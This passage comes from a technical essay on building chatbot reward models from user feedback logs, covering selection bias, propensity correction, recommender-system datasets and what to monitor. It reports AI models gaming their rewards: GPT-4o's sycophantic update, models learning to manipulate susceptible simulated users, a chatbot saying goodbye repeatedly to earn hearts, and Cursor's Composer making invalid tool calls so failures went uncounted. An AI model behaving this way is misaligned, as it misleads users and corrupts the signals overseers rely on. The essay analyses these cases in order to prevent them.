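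The paper's table reverses the labels its text gives the two variants, but swapping them doesn't explain the discrepancy, since both score far above the naive method. Either way, two models with the same stated loss differ by between 0.09 and 0.30 in R², while ImplicitRM leads its best rival by only 0.03 to 0.05. The two models may have had different learning rates or stopping points. Or the code may have skipped the rescaling, in which case each silent example would count as less than one full negative, and the variant would be a partial correction. Until someone finds the cause, the small differences between the better methods are weak evidence that one loss is superior to another.

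### Gains in policy training

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two language models with GRPO. They trained the reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF and ran 20 steps of policy training, with four answers per prompt. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged whether the trained policies answered harmful requests safely. The table gives the share of safe responses from Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of such requests:

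| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.765 |
| LaGAM | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.837 |
| SelectMix | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.841 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.883 |

On WildGuardMix, 23.5% of responses are unsafe with the naive reward, compared with 11.7% with ImplicitRM. The other policy, Qwen3-4B, shows the same pattern, scoring 0.809 with the naive reward, 0.870 with LaGAM and 0.897 with ImplicitRM.

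Neither a varying propensity nor the scale of the naive reward can explain these large gains. At a constant rate, a perfectly fitted naive model returns α × p, and α cancels in GRPO's advantages. That model would therefore have trained the same policy as a perfect reward.

The best explanation is probably that the naive model fits a finite log badly. Take two nearly identical answers with p = 0.9, in a log where α is 0.5. Suppose the user copied both, but the simulation hid one of the copies. The naive method trains on the labels 1 and 0, and a flexible network may fit some small difference between the answers to account for the gap. With correct estimates, ImplicitRM would train on 1 and 0.82, a much smaller gap. This would be a real benefit that a team with a small log might well want. But other methods that soften the labels of silent cases could also provide it, and it should shrink as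 the log grows. Repeating the experiment with a quarter, half and all of the data would test whether it does.

Chance and tuning may also contribute. The paper gives one score for each policy and reward model, with no spread across repeated runs. It also doesn't give the policies' scores before training, so readers can't tell whether the naive reward made them safer or less safe. The judge is instructed to count every refusal as safe, so a policy that refused all requests would score 1.0. A test of reward quality should also measure how often the policy refuses harmless requests.

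### The backbone's earlier training

The frozen language model that ImplicitRM's networks are built on was already a reward model and had very probably been trained on all three test datasets.

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a reward model of this type on about 849,000 pairs of answers. Almost half of the pairs came from the three datasets: 340,025 from UltraFeedback, 37,131 from HelpSteer and 26,874 from PKU-SafeRLHF. The code repository *RLHF Reward Modeling* lists ImplicitRM's default backbone with the same four benchmark scores that *RLHF Workflow* reports for its model. The backbone's page, sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1*, points to that repository for the training script and states that the licence derives from PKU-SafeRLHF.

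The backbone had already learned from the same kind of ratings, for the same kind of prompts, with no missing feedback, though none of this establishes that it had seen the exact answers in the test sets. The R² values in the first table are therefore a poor guide to what a team could expect on its own product, where no earlier model has learned from its users' true preferences.

The overlap doesn't explain why ImplicitRM beat the naive method, since both used the same backbone. Results with other backbones also support the comparison. On PKU-SafeRLHF, Wang and colleagues tried five general language models that aren't reward models:

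| Backbone | Naive R² | ImplicitRM R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.422 | 0.689 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.485 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.479 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.556 | 0.779 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.613 | 0.806 |

The gain is between 0.19 and 0.28 each time, so it doesn't depend on a backbone that has already seen the data. All five results come from the same constant-rate simulation, so they have the same limits as the main results. Repeating the test on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, where the labels are harder to predict, would be worthwhile.

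### A simulation with the problem in it

A better simulation would let t depend on the response. The public datasets are suitable, because UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt and HelpSteer has up to four. A team could build the test as follows:

1. Turn each rating into a probability of satisfaction, for example p = 0.8 for a score of 8 out of 10.
2. Give each response a propensity based on its form, such as t = 0.6 if it contains code or a list and t = 0.2 if it is plain prose.
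3. Simulate several users per response, draw satisfaction and action separately, and log a copy only when both occur.
4. Train every method on the log alone, including the choice of learning rate and stopping point.
5. Measure how often each reward model puts two answers to the same prompt in the right order.

In the first step, Wang and colleagues cut the ratings at the median, so each answer has a p of either 0 or 1. An answer with p = 0 is never copied, whatever its t, so its true copy rate can't exceed that of a satisfactory answer. With graded probabilities, an answer with a lower p can have a higher copy rate, as happened with answers A to D earlier.

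If t depends on length, it also matters whether longer or shorter answers get more copies. In the pairs that Dong and colleagues compiled, the preferred answers in UltraFeedback average 280 tokens (short pieces of text) and the rejected ones 211. In HelpSteer the averages are 116 and 89. PKU-SafeRLHF is more balanced, with averages of 70 and 75. In the first two datasets, giving longer answers more copies will often bias the data towards the better answer, so the test will overstate how well the naive method works. The test should therefore include a version in which shorter answers get more copies.

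The measure in the last step should replace R² as the main result, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. In an invented example, half of the prompts are easy and 90% of their answers are satisfactory, while the other half are hard and only 10% are. A model that returns 0.9 for every answer to an easy prompt and 0.1 for every answer to a hard one has an R² of 0.64, but it is useless for GRPO because all answers to a prompt get the same reward. A model that returns 0.5 for every satisfactory answer and 0 for every other has a lower R², 0.5, but ranks every satisfactory answer above every unsatisfactory one.

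The comparison also needs an upper limit, which a model with the true values of t can provide. If the naive method orders 60% of pairs correctly, ImplicitRM 65% and the model with known t 80%, then ImplicitRM has recovered a quarter of the accuracy lost to the bias. Another useful comparison would be a method that uses a few true labels, such as *CleanRM* (2026), whose experiments already include HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF.

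The team should train each method perhaps ten times from different random starting weights, and report the spread across runs as well as the average. If the trained models order anywhere from 55% to 75% of pairs correctly, a team with only a feedback log couldn't tell whether its own run was good or bad. Nobody should use true labels to decide when to stop training either, because such a team wouldn't have them. Wang and colleagues don't say which data they use for this decision.

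### What songs and coats have shown

A simulation contains only the biases that its designers thought of. Researchers who study recommender systems can do better with two public datasets in which real people rated items they chose and then rated items picked at random.

The older one, Yahoo! R3, comes from the radio study by Marlin and colleagues. It has about 312,000 ratings that 15,400 listeners chose to give, and 54,000 ratings that 5,400 of them gave to random songs. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) built the other, Coat, in *Recommendations as Treatments*. They asked 290 crowd workers to look through an online shop of 300 coats for the one they would most like to buy. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. With both datasets, researchers train a model on the ratings of items people chose and test it on the ratings of random items.

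Schnabel and colleagues also show why a held-out part of the log can't replace the random ratings. They took a set of film ratings, filled in the missing ones with a model, and then made high ratings more likely to be visible. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films. Another made the same mistake with an equal number of four-star films, which is much less serious. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026, but measured on the visible ratings alone they were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked far better. This happened because few one-star ratings were visible, which hid most of the mistakes with them. Weighting the visible ratings by the true propensities recovered the true errors.

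On the real datasets, they compared propensity weighting with an uncorrected model and with a joint model, which estimates ratings and missingness together as a hidden-group model does. These are the mean squared errors on the random ratings:

| Method | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propensity weighting | 0.989 | 1.093 |
| No correction | 1.891 | 1.202 |
| Joint model of ratings and missingness | 2.175 | 1.214 |
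| The same model, ignoring missingness | 2.166 | 1.220 |

Weighting cut the error by 48% on Yahoo! R3 and by 9% on Coat, so real selection bias can be large and a correction can remove much of it. But the joint model did worse than no correction on both datasets, and modelling the missing ratings barely changed its results. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that weighting does well because it doesn't need a full account of how ratings arise.

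Joint models sometimes do well. The best earlier result on Yahoo! R3 came from Marlin and Zemel's joint model, which models both the ratings and which ones are missing. Its squared error, 1.115, was not much higher than weighting's, and its absolute error was slightly lower (0.770 against 0.810). The specific assumptions about who rates what seem to matter more than the choice between weighting and joint modelling.

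On Yahoo! R3, the weighted model also used information that the uncorrected model lacked. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate how common each star rating is, and derived the propensities from that. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) does the same with 5% of the random ratings on Yahoo! R3 and 20% on Coat. So the success on songs is partly evidence for collecting random ratings, not only for the weighting formula. When Schnabel and colleagues tested weighting on Coat, they derived the propensities from visible facts about the workers and the coats, with no random ratings, and the gain was much smaller.

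Other corrections have since done well in such tests. *The Deconfounded Recommender* (2018) reports better results than classical methods on both datasets by all three of its measures. *AutoDebias* (2021) reports beating three methods for exposure bias on implicit feedback. These results call for some caution because researchers have reused the same two small test sets for years and tune their own methods most carefully.

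A chatbot team can copy several details of the design. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (2023) splits the random ratings into 10% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 80% for the final test, so that no rating serves two purposes. *StableDR* reports ranking measures alongside squared error. Marlin and colleagues checked whether people rate honestly when a researcher picks the song by comparing about 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song both by choice and on request, and the two ratings agreed well.

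The datasets also can't show how a correction treats users who never give feedback, a gap that matters for chatbots. Only the items were chosen at random, not the people. The radio listeners joined the study by clicking a link, and the 5,400 in the test set had all rated at least ten songs before. The coat workers had to rate 24 coats whether or not they were the type to leave ratings.

### Required ratings from randomly chosen users

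A chatbot team therefore has to pick the users at random as well. It can select a small random sample of conversations before anyone can copy anything, and require a rating in each. To test a reward model for GRPO, it needs ratings of two answers to the same prompt, so it should show each selected user a second answer and ask them to rate both, in random order.

To compare two reward models, the team needs ratings only for pairs of answers that the models rank differently, since all other pairs count equally for both. Suppose 500 users rate such pairs, and 200 are satisfied with exactly one of the two answers. If the corrected model preferred that answer in 125 cases and the naive model in 75, the corrected model was right in 62.5% of these cases, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. This is strong evidence that the correction improved the ranking of answers.

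The test works best with many pairs of answers that differ in length or format. If two answers are alike in form, their propensities are probably similar and the naive order is probably already right. A correction that does better only on such pairs may just be a better-fitted model, as in the simulation with a constant rate. Better results on pairs where one answer is prose and the other is code would be evidence that the correction has separated p from t.

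The last test is to train one policy with each reward model, assign users to the policies at random, and require ratings from a random sample of each policy's users. With 1,000 ratings per policy and about 60% of users satisfied, the standard error of the difference in satisfaction is 2.2 points, so the team could reliably detect a gap of about six points. The team shouldn't use the copy rate to decide, because copies can fall while satisfaction rises, as would happen if a policy switched from the long answer to the short one in the earlier example.

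## Checking that the feedback measures what it should

Hidden-group models correct for who responds, but a team that trains on feedback can still misread what the responses mean. Even a required rating from a randomly chosen user records only whether that person approves of an answer at the time. If users approve of something that is bad for them, a perfect correction will estimate that approval accurately, and training on the estimate will teach the policy to get more of it.

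In an invented example, people ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs and open a café. One answer flatters the plan, and the other lists the costs to check first:

| | Flattering answer | Frank answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy rate (f) | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Propensity (t) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Users who approve at once (p) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Users who still approve a month later | 0.3 | 0.5 |

People copy the list more readily, so the frank answer ranks first in the uncorrected log. Dividing each f by the correct t puts the flattering answer first, which matches users' immediate approval but not what they think a month later. Removing the selection bias made the ranking worse because the bias happened to offset this difference between immediate and later opinion. CausalRM's correction for mistaken feedback wouldn't help, because these users mean the approval they give.

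### Approval that users may regret

Something like this may happen in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* looks for Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three got a thumbs-up more often than average. Separately, the researchers found users who sent messages Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

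The ratings came from volunteers, so selection bias could explain part of this result. The classification also marks potential for harm, and most flagged conversations showed no sign that harm followed.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This would be hard to detect from average approval. If approval among those 2% rose from 50% to 100%, overall approval would rise by one percentage point.

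### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other changes, including new uses of memory and fresher data, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

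In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the problem. It believed they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this feedback had likely amplified the shift.

The ratings therefore probably contributed, but the account gives no result for the same update without them. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of training, so it is also unclear how much the new signal differed from previous practice. Neither account shows which error occurred. Most users may have liked the flattery, or those who liked it may have been more likely to give a rating.

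The tests before release did not catch the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive reactions. The user trials relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to win immediate approval should do well on these measures, so the results were weak evidence that the update was good for users.

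Requiring randomly chosen users to give ratings would probably not have revealed the problem either. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A smaller team can get some longer-term feedback by asking its randomly chosen raters again a few weeks later. In the café example, their new answers would fill in the last row of the table.

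### A live test with Love reactions

Han and colleagues measured what happens when a reward for user reactions gets more weight. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on the predicted Love reaction, alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
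| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% intervals for the two gains are about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one person often sends several, so the true uncertainty is larger and the smaller gain may be due to chance.

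The trained versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose messages made no sense. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

This could come from either error. If a goodbye only marks the moment when people react, it doubles t and leaves p unchanged, and a model with the right t would give no reward for it. If users like the cheerful tone, p is higher, and correcting for propensity will not remove the incentive.

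Ending conversations early can also raise the reaction rate. Suppose one conversation in 100 ends with a heart and each conversation has ten responses, so one response in 1,000 gets a heart. If the chatbot starts ending conversations after eight responses, the rate rises by 25%, to one in 800, even though no more users are pleased. A team should therefore count reactions per conversation as well as per response.

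### What a follow-up message means

Users often reveal what they think of an answer in their next message. These messages contain more detail than a heart reaction, but researchers disagree about how to read them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. The model judged 82% to be neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

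Different definitions probably explain much of this gap. Liu and colleagues count rephrased requests and requests for information the answer lacked as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues count relevant follow-up questions as positive because they treat them as a sign of engagement. A question such as "Can you explain the third step?" could therefore be labelled negative in one dataset and positive in the other.

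Automatic labelling adds further errors. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled in full, GPT-4o-mini correctly classified only 55% of messages as positive, negative or no feedback. If researchers fit a hidden-group model to such labels as though they were observed facts, they will count these mistakes as information about users.

Some feedback is clear but rewards the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues also studied conversations from a site where people compare models. In many of the prompts that led to praise, users were trying to get round a model's safety training, and they praised the model for complying. Peng and colleagues found that users also complained about correct refusals. They corrected about 572 such labels in a dataset of 186,000. Their smaller reward model then scored the correct refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases, up from 28.5%. But on harmless requests,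 the share of cases in which it scored the helpful answer higher fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

A few hundred misread responses can shift a reward model greatly, and correcting them can overcorrect the model. Han and colleagues tried to filter similar cases out of their Love data, but this helped only marginally, and they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

### Mixed results from training on follow-ups

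Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints improves a model. They took answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new ones, either from the original request alone or with the complaint in view. They then trained two small models on the new answers:

| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, request alone | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request alone | WildBench, with complaint |
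| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the test, but hurt in all four on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that the requirements in WildBench prompts are clear, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

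Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that evaluation by language models can miss the benefit of user feedback. They asked two models to revise 1,000 real answers, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the smaller model in 53% with it and 26% without it. Yet a language model that compared the two revisions usually preferred the one written without the complaint.

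The figures for real conversations are uncertain because another language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed poorly with human ones (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was good (0.81) when the researchers ran the test on answers into which they had inserted known errors. Even then, when only the larger model's revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge picked that revision just 55% of the time. A team therefore shouldn't rely on a language model to decide whether training on user feedback has worked.

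Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 48% of the complaints would apply to everyone who asked the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a real complaint, but most people who want pasta don't share it. An estimate of p can account for this because it averages over vegans and everyone else. A method that trains on the content of the complaint may teach the model to leave cheese out of everyone's recipes.

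Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues report better results with a method that needs no labels (*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, 2026). It computes how likely each token of the original answer would have been if the model had already seen the user's next message, then trains the model towards those probabilities. After training on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark scores, and its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose to 50.7%, and the score on a set of hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

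An unrelated next message barely changes the probabilities, so this method doesn't count a change of subject as dissatisfaction. But it still learns most from the users who choose to comment. The researchers also warn that it doesn't distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat whether a user values a Twitter notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable, V, and infer it from clicks, replies, viewing time and other behaviour. They define value through an anchor, a signal they trust enough to state how likely the user is to value the notification when the signal occurs. They chose the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

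A chatbot with a "This didn't help" button could use the same idea. Here are invented figures for 1,000 answers:

| | Copied | Not copied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers | 400 | 600 |
| Presses of the button | 8 (2%) | 42 (7%) |
| Estimated share without value | 20% | 70% |
| Estimated probability of value | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The team first assumes that half of the 1,000 answers have value. Only the 500 worthless answers can lead to a press, so 50 presses mean that users press the button for 10% of them. If that rate is the same whether or not users copied the answer, the 2% press rate for copied answers implies that 20% of them were worthless, and the 7% rate for uncopied answers implies 70%. The estimated shares with value are therefore 80% and 30%. If the team had assumed that 70% of all answers have value, these estimates would be 88% and 58%, and copied answers would still rank higher. Milli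 and colleagues likewise set the overall probability of value to 0.5 because it affects only the scale.

Their full model rests on three assumptions about the anchor:

- Whatever else a user did, the chance of pressing the button differs between valued and worthless items.
- Pressing it doesn't influence the other behaviours, which is reasonable if it is the last thing a user does.
- Once someone has pressed it, the behaviours that led up to the press say nothing more about value.

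The team must also specify which behaviours influence which. Twitter users were more likely to press "See less often" after opening a notification. Without this link, the model's estimated probability of value after a click was 0.32, below the starting point of 0.5. With it, the estimate was 0.65. To fit the link, the researchers compared randomly sent notifications, which they assumed had no value, with algorithmically chosen ones, which they assumed had value half the time. They call this a rough heuristic. They also judged the model by whether its results looked reasonable and had revised it when they didn't, so the sensible ordering of behaviours only weakly confirms the model.

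The four-group model also has an anchor, since it assumes that everyone who copies an answer is satisfied. Copying is the same common behaviour that fills the log, and the model lets the propensity to copy vary freely. Milli and colleagues allow common behaviours to be ambiguous and trust one rarer, explicit signal, but they make restrictive assumptions about when people send it. If users who copy answers are twice as ready to press the button as the chatbot example assumes, the 2% press rate means that 10% of copied answers were worthless instead of 20%.

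An anchor also has to be close to what the team wants. Nobody would press "This didn't help" on the flattering café answer until much later. Milli and colleagues reject Twitter's Favorite button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. Meta's users similarly leave hearts when saying goodbye. A failed test might serve as the anchor for a coding assistant, but a delayed rating would be better for advice.

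They recommend further checks from educational and psychological testing, such as asking people why they behaved as they did, comparing the measure with surveys, and watching what happens once the product relies on it. Interviewing 100 people who copied an answer would be cheap and could show how many wanted to keep it and how many wanted it corrected. Han and colleagues compared hearts with an outside measure, whether new users were active in their second week. Those who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of their first-day responses had 8% higher odds of being active then. That is mildly reassuring, although people can also return to a product because they depend on it.

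### How training changes who responds

A correction can be right when a team fits it and wrong soon afterwards, because the team estimated the propensities from answers that the old policy wrote. This argument follows from the basic model, and the figures here are invented. Suppose four answers to a prompt all have p = 0.6, but errors in the estimated propensities give them rewards of 0.48, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75. The errors nearly cancel on average, but GRPO makes the answer with the 0.75 reward more likely. Each round of training therefore moves the policy towards answers whose propensity the team has underestimated.

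Jackson and colleagues describe a policy that changed which of its results counted. Cursor at first discarded cases in which its coding model, Composer, made an invalid call to a tool such as a file reader. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never lowered its reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Through monitoring, the team saw that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

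They argue that real users expose such tricks sooner than a simulated test would, so each trick serves as a bug report. This is convincing for code, which fails visibly. Flattery is harder to catch this way because the users it affects may like it.

The users can also change. In the earlier example of professionals and casual users, the average propensity was 0.45. If half of the casual users left, the average would rise to 0.57 even if nobody's habits changed. Changes to the product have similar effects. Milli and colleagues note that watching a video presumably became a weaker signal once Twitter's videos started playing automatically.

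### What to monitor and when to refit

The most direct check is a small, continuing sample of required ratings, from which the team can re-estimate t for each kind of answer. With 1,000 ratings before a release and 1,000 after it, and p near 0.6, a change of 10% in t would stand out from the noise. Several other signs cost less:

- The copy rate rises while complaints rise too.
- The corrected satisfaction probability, f/t, exceeds 1 for some kind of answer.
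- The policy writes more answers of a kind that was rare when the team fitted the model, such as very long ones or ones that end with a goodbye.
- More cases drop out of the log because of errors or filters.
- A growing share of the copies comes from a small set of users.

A team can tolerate less drift when the competing answers are closer. If two typical answers have p = 0.7 and p = 0.6, a 17% change in their relative propensities can reverse their order, so the team should refit well before that point. It should also refit after any change to the buttons or a large change in who uses the product.

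Refitting requires both new ratings and new copies, because copies alone can't separate p from t. A product that ships a model every five hours, as Cursor can, would need 4,800 ratings a day to collect 1,000 for each version. Pooling ratings across several versions and limiting how far the policy moves between refits would be more practical.

Keeping a small random group of users on the old policy helps to show why t has changed. If t changes for them too, the users or the interface has changed. If it changes only under the new policy, the new answers caused the change. Delayed ratings help to check the feedback signal itself. If immediate approval rises while later approval falls, the signal is faulty, and re-estimating t won't fix it.

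### The case for using the data anyway

Logs are enormous, cost far less than paid labels, and cover what people actually ask. Wang and colleagues add that collecting copies and clicks doesn't interrupt anyone. With so much data, a team can also be selective. For example, Kleine Buening and colleagues used curated conversations from a subset that keeps only about 3% of WildChat.

Reward models trained on such data can compete with conventional ones. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers correct answers to merely stylish ones, Peng and colleagues' larger model scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. It did worse on another benchmark, RewardBench, scoring 86.0% against 95.1% for the best. Peng and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward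 model, and a small group of annotators can't offer that variety.

Live results also support the practice. In a test with Cursor's users, Jackson and colleagues found that edits from the newly trained model were 2.3% more likely to stay in the code, and that users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. An edit that stays is good evidence of value, since programmers usually remove code that doesn't work.

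The objections are strongest where users can't easily check an answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on health had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% in software development. A corrected copy rate is therefore a reasonable part of the reward for a coding assistant. For advice about health or relationships, a team would do better to keep immediate approval out of the reward and use it to choose conversations for people to review.
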